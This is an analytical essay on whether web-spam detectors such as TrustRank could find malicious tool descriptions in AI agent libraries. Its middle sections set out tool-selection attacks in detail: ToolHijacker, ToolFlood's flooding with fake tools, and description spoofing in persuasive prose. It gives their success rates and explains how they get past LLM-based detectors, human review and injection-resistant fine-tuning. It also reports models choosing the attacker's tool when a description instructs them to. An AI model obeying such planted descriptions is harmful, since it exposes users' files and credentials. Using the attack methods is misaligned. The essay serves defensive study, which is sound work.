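# Can web-spam detection methods such as TrustRank find malicious tools in the libraries of AI agents?

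## Web spam and tool libraries: what is being compared

Web spam is pages made or altered to rank higher in search results than they deserve. Researchers have worked on detecting it since the early 2000s. Some of their methods follow links outward from pages that people have checked, some examine wording, and some look for abnormal ranks. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling other software, now have a related problem. Many agents find tools by searching a large collection of short descriptions, and whoever writes a description has a reason to word it so that the search returns it and the model picks the tool.

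It is an open question whether methods built for the Web would catch such descriptions. TrustRank spreads trust from hand-checked pages along their links, and nobody appears to have published a test of it on a collection of tools. Much of the evidence therefore comes from document retrieval and from studies of the sites where developers publish tools, so a good part of the case is an argument by analogy. Its strength depends on how similar the Web and tool libraries are.

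### The search engine and its cheats

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Google's works in three stages. Automated programs crawl the Web and download pages, an indexing stage analyses and stores their content, and a serving stage matches each query with indexed pages and displays the most relevant. The result is a ranked list for a person to read, and people rarely read far down it. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019), they are interested in the top five or ten links, out of what may be thousands.

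*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) describes the classic ranking score as a combination of relevance and importance. Relevance depends on the query and is usually measured by comparing the query's words with the page's. The standard measure, TF-IDF, multiplies a term's share of the words on a page by the term's rarity in the whole collection. In the paper's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, a share of 0.2, and occurs in 4 of 40 documents, a rarity of 10, so it adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the page's relevance score. Importance is the same for every query, and search engines often infer it from links. PageRank, Google's original link algorithm, rates a page as important if several other important pages link to it, on the premise that people link to pages they find important.

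Page owners can write both words and links, so they can manufacture both relevance and importance. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define spamming as any deliberate action meant to give a page "unjustifiably favorable" relevance or importance, considering its true value. This broad definition includes much that the search-optimisation trade calls ethical, since the only test is whether the ranking rose without the page getting better. Their paper, as printed in AIRWeb's *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (2005), estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of the Web's content was spam.

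*Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* sorts most of the techniques into three families: link spam, content spam and page-hiding spam.

Links created to deceive a search engine can make a page seem more important than it is. A link farm is a group of pages that link to one another or to a target page in order to raise its rank. When Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina looked at a major search engine's results for "Kaiser pharmacy", the second result came from a site that had copied a few lines of dictionary definitions onto thousands of pages, each linking to dozens of others.

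Keyword stuffing inflates a page's relevance without telling the reader anything new. If the owner of the "apple" page adds the word six more times, the word's share rises from 6/30 to 12/36 and its contribution from 2 to about 3.3. Stuffing can also cover many different terms. One example in Google's current spam policies is a block of text that names every city and region for which a page is trying to rank.

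The third family hides text from people. The simplest method is white text on a white background, which the crawler reads but the visitor can't see. In cloaking, the server sends the crawler a different page from the one visitors get, for instance a page about travel destinations when visitors get one selling discount drugs. Hiding doesn't raise a page's rank by itself, but it keeps visitors and the search company's inspectors from noticing the stuffing or the links that do.

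### The agent and its tool library

Web search itself has since adopted language models, and Google now counts attempts to manipulate its AI-generated answers as spam. When an agent chooses a tool, the process is even further from traditional web search, because no person has to see the ranked list.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to outside software. The agent's software requests a list of the tools a server provides and calls the ones the model selects. The release post for the July 2026 version reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

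An agent knows a tool by its tool document, which gives the tool's name, a description and a definition of its interface. *Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, gives the example of a weather tool named "get_weather", with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and an interface that takes one piece of text, a city name or zip code. Whoever runs the tool's server supplies all of this. The specification tells the agent's software to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

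An agent's tool library is the set of tool documents it can search. Many of these documents come from registries, which are public sites where developers publish tools for others to install. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that one registry, mcp.so, had more than 20,000 tools about a year after its launch, and that another, skillsmp, had more than 934,000 within several months. Some registries do little vetting. The official Model Context Protocol registry ties each server's name to a verified GitHub account or web domain, which establishes who published it, but leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that copy the listings.

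Skillsmp offers agent skills, which are closely related to tools. Agent Skills, the format's official site, defines a skill as a folder containing written instructions for a kind of task, often with code. At startup, the agent loads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running the code if needed. Anthropic, which developed the format, has the agent put the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the text a model receives before any request. The model therefore receives a skill's description without a search having to select it first.

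### One request, two steps

Suppose a user asks an agent with several thousand tools, "What is the weather in San Francisco?" The agent could give the model every tool document, but that would use many tokens (the word fragments that models process) and make the model choose less accurately. *Tool search tool*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, puts the definitions from a typical five-service setup at about 55,000 tokens and warns that accuracy falls once there are more than 30 to 50 tools. So the agent first narrows the set of tools. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) divides the procedure into two steps, retrieval and selection.

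In retrieval, one encoder turns the request into a vector, a list of numbers, and a second encoder does the same for each tool document. Training places texts of similar meaning in similar directions. The retriever then scores every document against the request, commonly by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the request's vector, d is the document's, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. The request is (4, 3), the weather tool is (3, 4) and a file-search tool is (4, −3), so all three have length 5. The weather tool scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and the file-search tool scores (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28. Some retrievers use the plain dot product q · d, in which a longer vector can score higher even if its direction is no closer to the request's. Either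 way, the retriever keeps the k documents with the highest scores, called the "top k".

To select a tool, a language model receives one prompt containing, in order, an instruction to choose the most suitable tool, the user's request, the k tool documents, and an instruction to answer with one tool's name. If the user asks for the weather forecast in San Francisco, for example, the model outputs "get_weather". The agent then calls that tool with "San Francisco" as the location and passes the forecast back to the user.

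Deployed systems differ from this scheme in ways that affect the comparison with the Web. Tool search is on by default in Anthropic's kit for building agents. The built-in search in Anthropic's documentation covers up to 10,000 tools held back in this way and returns five by default, but it does not use vectors unless the developer adds them. It offers either pattern matching, in which Claude searches for a string such as "weather", or BM25, a keyword formula from the same family as TF-IDF. Under BM25, repeating a word can still raise a tool's ranking, within limits, much as it did for pages on the early Web. Pattern matching ignores repetition and favours descriptions that contain many different terms. Vector search compares overall meaning, so it favours descriptions that resemble the request as a whole.

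OpenAI's *Tool search* documents another arrangement. The model starts with the names and descriptions of everything searchable and chooses which full definitions to load, so a language model does the reading in both steps.

### The description and the code behind it

Hu and colleagues argue that an attack through a tool succeeds only if a user installs the tool, a model selects it, and its code does something harmful. The tool's name and description help with installation and selection. A malicious tool can do more harm than a spam page, which a visitor can close. A tool on the user's own machine runs with the agent's privileges, which can include reading the user's files and stored passwords.

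A tool's code can be harmful even when its description gives no sign of it. To build test cases, Hu and colleagues planted harmful functions in 5,727 real tools and left their descriptions unchanged. Checking the description would not reveal the harm in such a tool; that requires inspecting the code, or perhaps having some reason to distrust the publisher. Conversely, a tool with harmless code can have a description that promises far more than the tool does and draws tasks away from better ones. Web-spam methods apply most naturally to descriptions, so the target of detection here is the malicious tool document, one written to get an attacker's tool retrieved and chosen, whatever its code then does.

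The official Model Context Protocol registry's policy treats a server as removable if its description is "stuffed with marketing copy" and its implementation is unrelated to that description. This very nearly matches the 2005 definition of web spam. The registry does not remove servers merely for being low quality or having security vulnerabilities.

Honest tool descriptions are harder to distinguish from spam than the policy makes it seem. Anthropic advises developers to include the keywords that users use when they describe tasks, and a spammer would do the same. The difference is whether the tool works as described, which can't be determined from the text alone. Any detector that relies on text will therefore flag some honest developers who only followed the documentation.

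### What the web methods take for granted

Link-based detection needs connections that carry honest endorsement. A link is useful evidence because someone chose to make it, usually for a reason related to the page it points to. *Web Spam Detection* observes that similar pages link to each other more often than dissimilar ones, and that spam tends to cluster. TrustRank relies on a stronger assumption, that good pages seldom link to bad ones. In the Model Context Protocol's specification, a tool definition can hold a name, a display title, a description, icons, input and output schemas, and annotations, but none of these fields is meant to point to another developer's tool. Link-based detection would therefore need some other connection to replace the hyperlink, one that an attacker cannot easily fake.

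Methods that examine wording or ranks work only if the cheating leaves a trace, as it often did on the Web. A page stuffed with one phrase reads oddly, and a page stuffed with a huge range of words turns up for unrelated queries. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel, writing in the AIRWeb proceedings, thought link farms were fairly easy to identify from the pattern of links alone, and worried more about spam links in the comments of honest blogs. A malicious tool document aimed only at weather requests leaves fewer traces. It needs to rank highly for only one kind of task, and under vector search a fluent sentence about forecasts may be enough, without any repeated words.

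The last assumption is that a page's text cannot persuade or instruct the system that scores it. This was so safe on the Web that it was rarely stated. If a page contains the sentence "rank this page first", TF-IDF counts the four words and PageRank ignores them. An attacker could feed these formulas false inputs, but neither formula follows instructions in the text. A language model that selects tools receives the tool documents and its own instructions in one run of text, and a description can include reasons to prefer its tool or orders to choose it. Security researchers call planting such orders prompt injection. ToolHijacker, an attack built by Shi and colleagues, writes one part of the description for the retriever and another for the model that selects the tool. A detector that is itself a language model is also exposed, because it must read the suspect text to judge it.

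## How a malicious tool document gets retrieved and chosen

Suppose someone publishes a weather tool and wants agents to use it instead of the honest ones. Once the tool is in an agent's library, its document must get through both retrieval and selection, so the attacker's chance of winning a request is the product of two probabilities:

P(chosen) = P(retrieved) × P(chosen, given retrieved)

The attack fails if the malicious document is very unlikely to be retrieved, or very unlikely to be chosen once retrieved, however likely the other step is. Researchers have measured texts that do very well at one step and fail at the other, in both directions.

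### One description in two parts

ToolHijacker, the attack by Shi and colleagues, splits the malicious tool's description into two parts, one for the retriever and one for the model that chooses a tool. The first part resembles the requests the attacker expects, and it can be a plain statement of what the tool does. The second part pushes the model to choose this tool over others.

The attackers in these tests know which task they want to capture, but not how users will phrase it. They can't see the other documents in the library, the number k, or the internals of the retriever and the model, and they can't send the target system trial requests. But they can build an imitation of it from other models, with invented requests and rival tools, and tune the malicious document's text until the imitation chooses it. The attack then works on the real target only if text that works on one model also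 works on another.

Shi and colleagues made two versions of the attack. In the prose version, a language model writes and rewrites whole sentences. The token version changes individual tokens, guided by calculations inside open models, and its text can read less naturally.

They tested both on two tool libraries. MetaTool has 199 harmless tools from OpenAI's plugins, and ToolBench has 9,650 from RapidAPI, a marketplace for software interfaces. For each library they chose ten tasks, such as finding pictures of space or planning a trip, and prepared 100 phrasings of each, making 1,000 requests. They added a malicious document for the task, had the retriever fetch five documents per request, and recorded the attack success rate, here the share of requests for which the model picked the attacker's tool.

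### Results on the models of 2024

Without an attack, the eight models in the study picked a suitable tool for between 90.5 and 99.6 per cent of requests. With the prose version in the library, GPT-4o picked the attacker's tool for 96.7 per cent of requests on MetaTool and 88.2 per cent on ToolBench. With the token version, it did so for 92.2 per cent on MetaTool and 83.9 per cent on ToolBench. The lowest rate for any model was 74.3 per cent, for Claude 3 Haiku on ToolBench. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

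The retriever almost always returned the malicious document. It did so for at least 99.9 per cent of requests on MetaTool, and on ToolBench for 96.1 per cent with the prose version and 97.8 per cent with the token version. When the prose version was run against GPT-4o on ToolBench, the attack failed on about 4 requests in 100 because the document wasn't retrieved, and on another 8 because the model selected a different tool. Enlarging the library reduced the attack's success only slightly. When Shi and colleagues increased ToolBench from 2,500 tools to 7,500, the prose version's success rate fell from 95.8 to 92.8 per cent.

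These numbers are a little less solid than 1,000 requests per library would suggest. Each library had only ten tasks, each with its own malicious document, so the averages rest on ten documents for each version. Each version was also tuned against one of the eight target models, so the attacker had in effect practised on that target. The attack also worked on the other targets, so this practice wasn't necessary. In a separate test on one task, Shi and colleagues tuned the prose version against each of the eight models in turn, and the average success rate across all the targets never fell below 94.75 per cent. Their explanation is that the models respond alike because they learned from overlapping data with similar training aims. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the attack transfers, not why.

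The malicious documents also matched few requests outside their target task. Shi and colleagues tested both versions of the space-picture document on the 900 requests from the other nine MetaTool tasks. The retriever returned the prose version for two of them (0.22 per cent), and the model never chose it. The retriever returned the token version for 4 per cent, and the model chose it once. Neither version turned up for many unrelated queries, a sign that can expose a keyword-stuffed web page.

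### Being found and being chosen

The study's most informative experiment is an ablation, a test in which researchers remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. Shi and colleagues ran the space-picture task against GPT-4o with the full description, with only the retrieval part, and with only the selection part. The last column of this table is the second factor of the product, calculated from the other two.

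| Version | Text in the description | Retrieved | Chosen | Chosen, given retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Both parts | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Prose | Retrieval part only | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Prose | Selection part only | 65% | 63% | 97% |
| Token | Both parts | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Token | Retrieval part only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Token | Selection part only | 99% | 16% | 16% |

When the attacker's document contained only the retrieval part, every search returned it, but GPT-4o almost never used the tool. A model picking at random from five documents would have chosen it 20 per cent of the time. MetaTool contains five legitimate tools for this task, including one called NASATool, so GPT-4o may have had options that looked better.

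On its own, the prose version's selection part was missed by a third of the searches, but GPT-4o chose it 97 per cent of the time when the retriever returned it. The two parts' roles are less distinct in the token version. Its selection part was found in 99 per cent of searches on its own because, according to Shi and colleagues, the tuning had left a good deal of information about the task in it. Yet GPT-4o chose it only 16 per cent of the time, which suggests that it had been tuned to work with the retrieval part and lost most of its effect without it.

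Older prompt-injection methods, like a selection part with nothing to get it retrieved, fail mainly because their text has little to do with the task, so the search seldom returns it. Shi and colleagues put five kinds of handwritten instruction into tool descriptions, and the highest success rate against GPT-4o was 28.2 per cent. The simplest kind, a bare instruction, succeeded for 6 per cent of requests on MetaTool. PoisonedRAG, an attack designed to plant false answers in document collections, does take account of retrieval, and it reached 39.3 per cent on MetaTool and 58.3 per cent on ToolBench.

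A tool document needs a high rank to be chosen, but a high rank is far from sufficient, because the document still has to compete within a shortlist of five. Rank mattered more on the Web. Spammers also needed a person to click, but so few people read past the top results that a high rank achieved most of what spammers wanted. The 2005 definition of web spam doesn't include persuading whoever reads the list, and the field had little need to include it.

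The ablation covers one task, one model and one retriever, so the 5 per cent figure may not hold in other settings. But the gap between 5 and 99 per cent is too wide to leave much doubt about the direction of the effect. This makes web-spam methods hard to adapt, because a detector that looks for undeserved rank examines the retrieval part of the attack, which is the half that looks most legitimate. That part may accurately describe what the tool does and fully deserve its rank.

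### When rank alone is enough

The simplest exception is a search that returns one document. When Shi and colleagues set k to 1, the retriever returned the prose version's document for 89 per cent of requests, and the model chose it each time because it had no alternative. Tool search resembles the Web more closely when it returns fewer documents.

An attacker can get a similar result by taking every place on the shortlist. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) tested an attack that publishes many tools, each worded to be close to many expected requests. If all five retrieved documents belong to the attacker, the model can only pick an attacker's tool, regardless of how the descriptions affect its choice. On a version of ToolBench with 11,759 tools, the attack added 145 documents on average, or about 1.2 per cent of the library. These documents filled all five places for 91 per cent of requests,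 and the three models tested chose one of the attacker's tools 94.6 to 96.1 per cent of the time.

Wording the tools to match particular requests matters more here than the number of tools. When Jawad and Brunel added 200 untargeted tools, the success rate on ToolBench was at most 1 per cent. The requests in these tests came from ten chosen tasks, so the attack floods a topic rather than a whole library.

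Of the attacks on tool libraries described so far, this one most resembles a link farm, because one party acts through many false identities (a Sybil attack) and relies on quantity. Jawad and Brunel argue that open registries make it realistic, because a publisher needs only a free GitHub account or a cheap domain name and faces no limit on the number of tools. The attack is also more conspicuous than publishing a single document, since a registry operator could in principle notice 145 new tools aimed at the same few tasks.

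Where a language model does the reading in both retrieval and selection, as in OpenAI's tool search, text that sways models may get a malicious tool through both steps. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) contains a small exploratory test of this sort. A language model that shortlisted tools included a poisoned one in all 39 tasks when the tool's description bluntly commanded the model to select it, but in none when the description used either of two softer wordings. The test used only one poisoned tool, and nobody had tuned the softer wordings, so it reveals little about how well careful prose can work. It does show that softer wording does not automatically sway a model.

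### From orders to ordinary prose

Shi and colleagues describe ToolHijacker's documents as free of obvious instructions, but Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) reran the attack in *Spoofing the Toolbox* and report that its descriptions still contain explicit directives to choose the tool, which a person or a program can spot. They set out to get a tool chosen without such directives.

The attack imitates one legitimate tool. The malicious description begins as a rewording of the legitimate one and must stay close to it in meaning and read at least as fluently. As with ToolHijacker, the attacker tunes the text against a stand-in model and never sees the target agent. The finished description reads like ordinary product copy, with an explanation of what the tool does and some mild assurance about its quality.

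Dai and colleagues tested only selection. They gave the agent 10 to 20 tools directly, including the honest tool and its imitation, so it didn't have to search for them. The tools came from MetaTool, from a set the researchers assembled of 144 tools on real Model Context Protocol servers, and from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that need several tools in sequence. Judging from how vector search works, a description that stays close to an honest tool's would probably be retrieved about as often, but the experiment didn't test this.

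On Llama 3.3 70B, the model used for tuning, the attack succeeded 83.23 per cent of the time on average. With 10 tools on offer, it succeeded on 88.65 per cent of requests in the researchers' own set and 87.94 per cent in MetaTool. With 20 tools, it succeeded on 80.14 per cent in both. The attack was nearly as successful on models that weren't used for tuning, averaging 81.91 per cent across four of them. The highest figure was 92.13 per cent, on GPT-5. With no attack, GPT-5 picked the correct tool from the same set 91.06 per cent of the time, so it chose the imitation about as reliably as it otherwise chose the original. On the newest model in the study, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 from 2026, the attack succeeded 75.18 per cent of the time.

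These rates should be judged against a different baseline from ToolHijacker's. The imitation describes nearly the same tool as the original, so a model with no preference between them would pick the imitation about half the time. A success rate of 82 per cent therefore means that the wording changed the choice in roughly 30 of every 100 requests. A variation with three honest tools that could each satisfy the request is a cleaner test. A model with no preference would choose the attacker's tool 25 per cent of the time, but the model tested chose it 75.88 per cent of the time. In another variation, Dai and colleagues offered the agent the honest description alongside descriptions produced by five different attacks, including their own. The agent chose the description from their attack 50.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 17 per cent expected from an even split among the six.

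The same experiments also tested ToolHijacker. Against GPT-5, it succeeded 80.85 per cent of the time on the new tool set and 88.65 per cent on MetaTool, so it still worked against a more capable model. On Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, however, its success rate on the new tool set dropped to 42.55 per cent, compared with 90.78 per cent for the newer attack. Dai and colleagues think ToolHijacker's wording was fitted too closely to the model used for tuning. For an attacker, plain persuasive prose has the advantage of being harder to notice and, if they are right, it also transfers better between models.

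### What people noticed

Some agent software, such as the coding agent Cline, shows the user a tool's description and asks for permission before calling the tool. A user who sees an instruction in the description telling the model to choose the tool might well refuse, so the instruction could make the attack fail even if the model obeys it.

Dai and colleagues tested whether people would notice anything wrong with the descriptions their new attack produced. They recruited 20 people through the research platform Prolific and showed them sets of six descriptions of the same tool, one honest and five produced by different attacks. Participants ranked the descriptions in each set from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6), and five people ranked each of the 20 sets. The average rank was 4.03 for honest descriptions, 4.00 for those from the new attack, 2.68 for ToolHijacker's, and 2.57 for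 descriptions wrapped in a tag marking them as important.

Only the last two differed from the honest descriptions by a statistically significant margin. The remaining two attacks, which also rely on attractive wording, scored 3.90 and 3.81, so people failed to pick out any of the three that avoided open commands. With 20 raters, the study could have missed a modest difference, and a forced ranking can't show whether participants would have found any description suspicious in ordinary use. Still, the raters had the honest text beside the imitations and knew to look for something suspicious, whereas a user approving a tool call usually has neither advantage.

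An earlier and even smaller test by Shi and colleagues suggests that the side-by-side view matters a lot. Six people looked through lists of 200, 400 and 600 tools that included seven of ToolHijacker's documents. They missed at least 71 per cent of the malicious documents and wrongly flagged between 5.6 and about 30 per cent of the harmless ones. The same kind of description stood out clearly when Dai and colleagues showed it next to five alternatives, but among hundreds of tools, people tend to miss even a document that contains a command.

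### Why the change of style matters for detection

The publisher of an honest tool has little reason to tell the model to disregard its other options, so a detector can look for such an order without knowing anything about the tool or its publisher. Honest publishers do make mild claims that their tools are reliable or precise, and a detector that flags these claims will also flag many honest tools. In tests by Dai and colleagues, a detector built on a language model caught most of ToolHijacker's descriptions and none of the newer ones.

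Training the model to resist injected orders runs into the same difficulty. Shi and colleagues tried ToolHijacker on models fine-tuned with StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that teach a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any that appear in outside data. The attack still succeeded between 84.6 and 99.6 per cent of the time. Such training can teach a model to disobey orders in a tool document, but the model still needs the descriptions to choose a tool, so it can be influenced by anything in them that reads as a reason to choose the malicious one.

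If the attacker has copied an honest tool's description almost word for word, the publisher may be the only important difference between the two documents. Telling them apart without examining the tools themselves would require a record of which publishers to trust, and a way to extend it to the thousands of publishers nobody has examined.

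## How TrustRank works and how well it did on the web

TrustRank uses a small number of checked web pages to estimate which of a much larger number of unchecked pages are good. In 2004, search companies employed people who could recognise spam, but nobody could inspect billions of pages. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) proposed in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* that an expert check a few pages and that a program then follow links outward from the good ones to find others that are probably good.

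### PageRank and its weak spot

TrustRank is PageRank with one term changed. PageRank gives a page p the score

r(p) = α × (sum of r(q)/ω(q) over all pages q that link to p) + (1 − α)/N

Here ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages, and α is a decay factor, usually 0.85. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, so the most valuable link comes from a high-scoring page with few other links. Since every score depends on other scores, the program starts with rough values and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores barely change. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) reports that this took about 52 rounds for 322 million links.

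The same paper explains the score by imagining a surfer who clicks on links at random and occasionally gets bored and jumps to some other page. With α at 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85 per cent of the time and jumps the other 15 per cent. A page's PageRank is the share of visits it gets in the long run.

The jumps account for the second term, which gives every page 0.15/N whether or not other pages link to it. A link farm collects these small amounts, so a spammer can raise a page's score without getting links from anyone else's site. Suppose a spammer makes 1,000 pages that nobody else links to, each with a single link to a target page. Each fake page has a score of 0.15/N and passes on 85 per cent of it, so together they add 850 × 0.15/N to the target. The target then scores 851 times as much as a page with no incoming links.

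The surfer's jumps can favour some pages over others. In one experiment in *The PageRank Citation Ranking*, all the jumps went to the home page of the computer scientist John McCarthy, which raised the scores of pages close to it. The paper calls such personalised rankings "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests", because a page can rise only if it gets links from an important page or many unimportant ones. At worst, a business could buy links on important sites, which costs money.

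### Jumping only to checked pages

TrustRank sends the jumps to pages that an expert has checked and found good. In matrix form, the scores are the solution of

t = αTt + (1 − α)d

The vector t holds every page's trust score. T represents the links, and its entry for the pair (p, q) is 1/ω(q) if q links to p and 0 if it doesn't. The vector d sets where trust starts. In PageRank every entry of d is 1/N, while in TrustRank the good seeds share a total of 1 equally and every other page gets 0.

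This means the spammer's 1,000 pages can't give the target any trust by themselves. Each starts with none, so it has none to pass on, and a million such pages would do no better. The target needs a link from a page outside the farm that already has some trust. If that link brings in an amount x, the target can pass it to the farm's pages and have them send it back, but with α at 0.85 the total can't exceed x/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6x, however many pages the farm has. This limit is the method's most attractive property against an attacker who uses many false identities, as ToolFlood does with its 145 tool documents.

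TrustRank depends on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, which Gyöngyi and colleagues call the approximate isolation of the good set. They reason that spam pages exist to mislead search engines and offer readers little, so people who make good pages have little reason to link to them. Spam pages often link to good pages, but they gain nothing by it under TrustRank.

Approximate isolation fails when spammers trick the owners of good pages. On an unmoderated message board, spammers can post links to their own pages, which then appear to have the board's endorsement. They can also build a honey pot, a set of pages that contains something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, along with hidden links to spam. When people link to the documentation, the hidden links pass some of the benefit to the spam pages. A honey pot is harder to rule out than a spammed message board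 because people link to it in good faith and the pages they link to are useful.

### Why trust weakens with distance

Gyöngyi and colleagues build up to their formula from a simpler scheme that fails, which they test on an invented web of seven pages. Pages 1 to 4 are good and pages 5 to 7 are bad. Page 1 links to page 2, page 2 to pages 3 and 4, page 3 to page 2, page 4 to page 5, page 5 to pages 6 and 7, and page 6 to page 3. The link from page 4 to page 5 is the only one from a good page to a bad one.

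In the simpler scheme, an expert checks pages 1, 3 and 6, and every page within a fixed number of links of a good seed gets full trust. With a limit of two links, all four good pages and no bad ones get full trust. With a limit of three, trust also passes from page 4 to page 5, which is bad, so one of the three pages trusted without being checked is bad. Trust should therefore fall with distance from a good seed, because more distant pages are less certain to be good.

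One way to weaken trust as it spreads is to multiply it by a number β below 1 at every link. If a seed has a trust of 1, a page one link away gets β and a page two links away gets β². Another way is to split each page's trust equally among its links. If one seed has two links and another has three, a page that both link to receives 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. The argument for splitting is that people usually choose a handful of links with some care, while a page with hundreds probably includes a few bad ones. TrustRank's formula does both, using α to reduce trust at every link and the matrix T to split it.

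### The seven pages scored

Before trust can spread, someone must choose the seed pages for the expert to check. Gyöngyi and colleagues prefer pages from which trust can reach many others. Finding the best set is computationally infeasible on a large web, so they approximate it with inverse PageRank, which is PageRank calculated with every link reversed. A page scores highly if it links to many pages that themselves link to many pages. They also considered choosing seeds with high ordinary PageRank, reasoning that it matters most to judge the pages people see correctly, but inverse PageRank did slightly better on artificial webs.

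On the seven-page web, inverse PageRank ranks page 2 first with 0.13, then page 4 with 0.10 and page 5 with 0.09. An expert who has time to check three pages finds that 2 and 4 are good and 5 is bad. Pages 2 and 4 become the seeds, each with a starting share of 1/2. The table shows the trust scores after 20 rounds with α = 0.85, next to the ordinary PageRank scores for the same links.

| Page | Status | Incoming links from | PageRank | TrustRank |
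|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | None | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | Good, seed | 1, 3 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Good | 2, 6 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 4 | Good, seed | 2 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Bad | 4 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Bad | 5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 7 | Bad | 5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Page 4 gets 0.15 × 1/2 = 0.075 as a seed and 0.85 × 0.18/2, or about 0.076, from page 2, for a total score of about 0.15. Page 4 links only to page 5, so page 5 receives 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13. Page 5 then splits its trust between pages 6 and 7.

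Two of these scores are badly wrong. Page 1 is good, but it isn't a seed and nothing links to it, so no trust can reach it and its score is 0. Page 5 is bad, but it gets 0.13 because one good page links to it. That puts it ahead of page 3, a good page that ordinary PageRank had ranked well above it. Overall, TrustRank and PageRank do equally well here, since each puts four of the twelve possible pairs of a good and a bad page in the wrong order. The example shows how much trust a single link from a seed to a bad page can carry, though seven invented pages can't show how often this happens on the real Web.

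The expert had already looked at page 5 and found it bad. TrustRank uses that verdict only to keep the page out of the seed set, so the page still receives trust. A search company would presumably delete the page, but the formula does not penalize known spam.

### The test on 31 million sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues ran TrustRank on everything the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They grouped the several billion pages into 31,003,946 sites and calculated trust for each site instead of each page.

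Choosing the seeds took a lot of manual work. The sites with the highest inverse PageRank included a lot of spam, because some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites compiled by volunteers, and their copies linked to a great many sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues took the top 25,000 sites and dropped those that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. They examined the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178. Each had to be free of spam and controlled by an identifiable body, such as a government agency, a university or a company, because these sites seemed less likely to turn to spam later.

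To evaluate TrustRank, Gyöngyi and colleagues ranked all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each with 5 per cent of the total score. The top group had 86 sites and the bottom one had 5 million. They drew 50 sites at random from each group, and the first author spent weeks judging them. Of these 1,000 sites, 613 were good, 135 were spam, and 252 were unusable, mostly because they were empty or no longer existed. Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledge that using one of the method's inventors as the judge risked bias, but they couldn't find an expert at a search company with time for the work.

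They then divided the TrustRank ranking into groups of the same sizes as the PageRank groups. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam. Under PageRank, almost 20 per cent of the sampled sites in the second group were spam, and the share rose to half in the ninth and tenth. TrustRank moved spam sites from PageRank's second group down by seven groups on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were. So TrustRank did well at keeping spam out of the top results, which is what a search engine needs most. A later measure called spam mass is based on the gap between a page's PageRank and its trust.

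The paper also reports a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.55 for finding good sites, rather than spam, when the sites in the top ten groups are counted as trusted. The precision means that 86 per cent of the trusted sites were good. Trusting every site would have given a precision of 0.82, since 613 of the 748 sites were good. The recall means that 55 per cent of the good sites were among the trusted ones.

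These two figures are enough to work out roughly how the method would do as a spam detector.

| | Good sites | Spam sites |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted (top ten groups) | 337 | 55 |
| Not trusted | 276 | 80 |

Although a high trust score is good evidence that a site is honest, a low one is poor evidence that it is spam. A detector that flagged every site outside the top ten groups would miss 41 per cent of spam sites and flag 45 per cent of good ones, and more than three quarters of the sites it flagged would be good. Gyöngyi and colleagues instead suggested using the scores to choose sites for a person to inspect, or to adjust a ranking.

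A low score can mean that a site is spam or only that it is obscure. Of the sites, 13,197,046 (43 per cent) had no links from other sites, so they all had a trust score of 0 and TrustRank couldn't rank them against each other. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this tolerable, since sites without incoming links also rank low in search results and few people see them. That reasoning holds only if the search takes links into account. When an agent retrieves tools by the similarity of their text, an unknown tool can come first on the day someone publishes it. The operator of a tool library would have to either block tools with a score of 0, which shuts out honest newcomers, or admit them, which lets in any attacker with a new account.

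The idea of measuring distance from trusted pages has lasted. The U.S. Department of Justice's exhibits in its antitrust case against Google include notes of an interview with a Google engineer, which describe PageRank as "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source" and as an input to Google's quality score. According to another exhibit, Google uses more than 100 raw signals, so its trusted sources don't decide the ranking alone.

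### Spreading distrust from known spam

If good pages seldom link to bad ones, a page that links to spam is probably spam too. Krishnan and Raj built Anti-TrustRank on this inference (in Davison, Najork and Converse, eds., 2006, *SIGIR 2006 Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*). They start from known spam pages, reverse every link and run the same calculation as TrustRank, so that distrust spreads to the pages that link to spam, then to the pages that link to those. They choose spam pages with high PageRank as seeds because many pages lead to these within a few links, and the spam pages nearby are likely to rank high as well, which makes them the most important to find.

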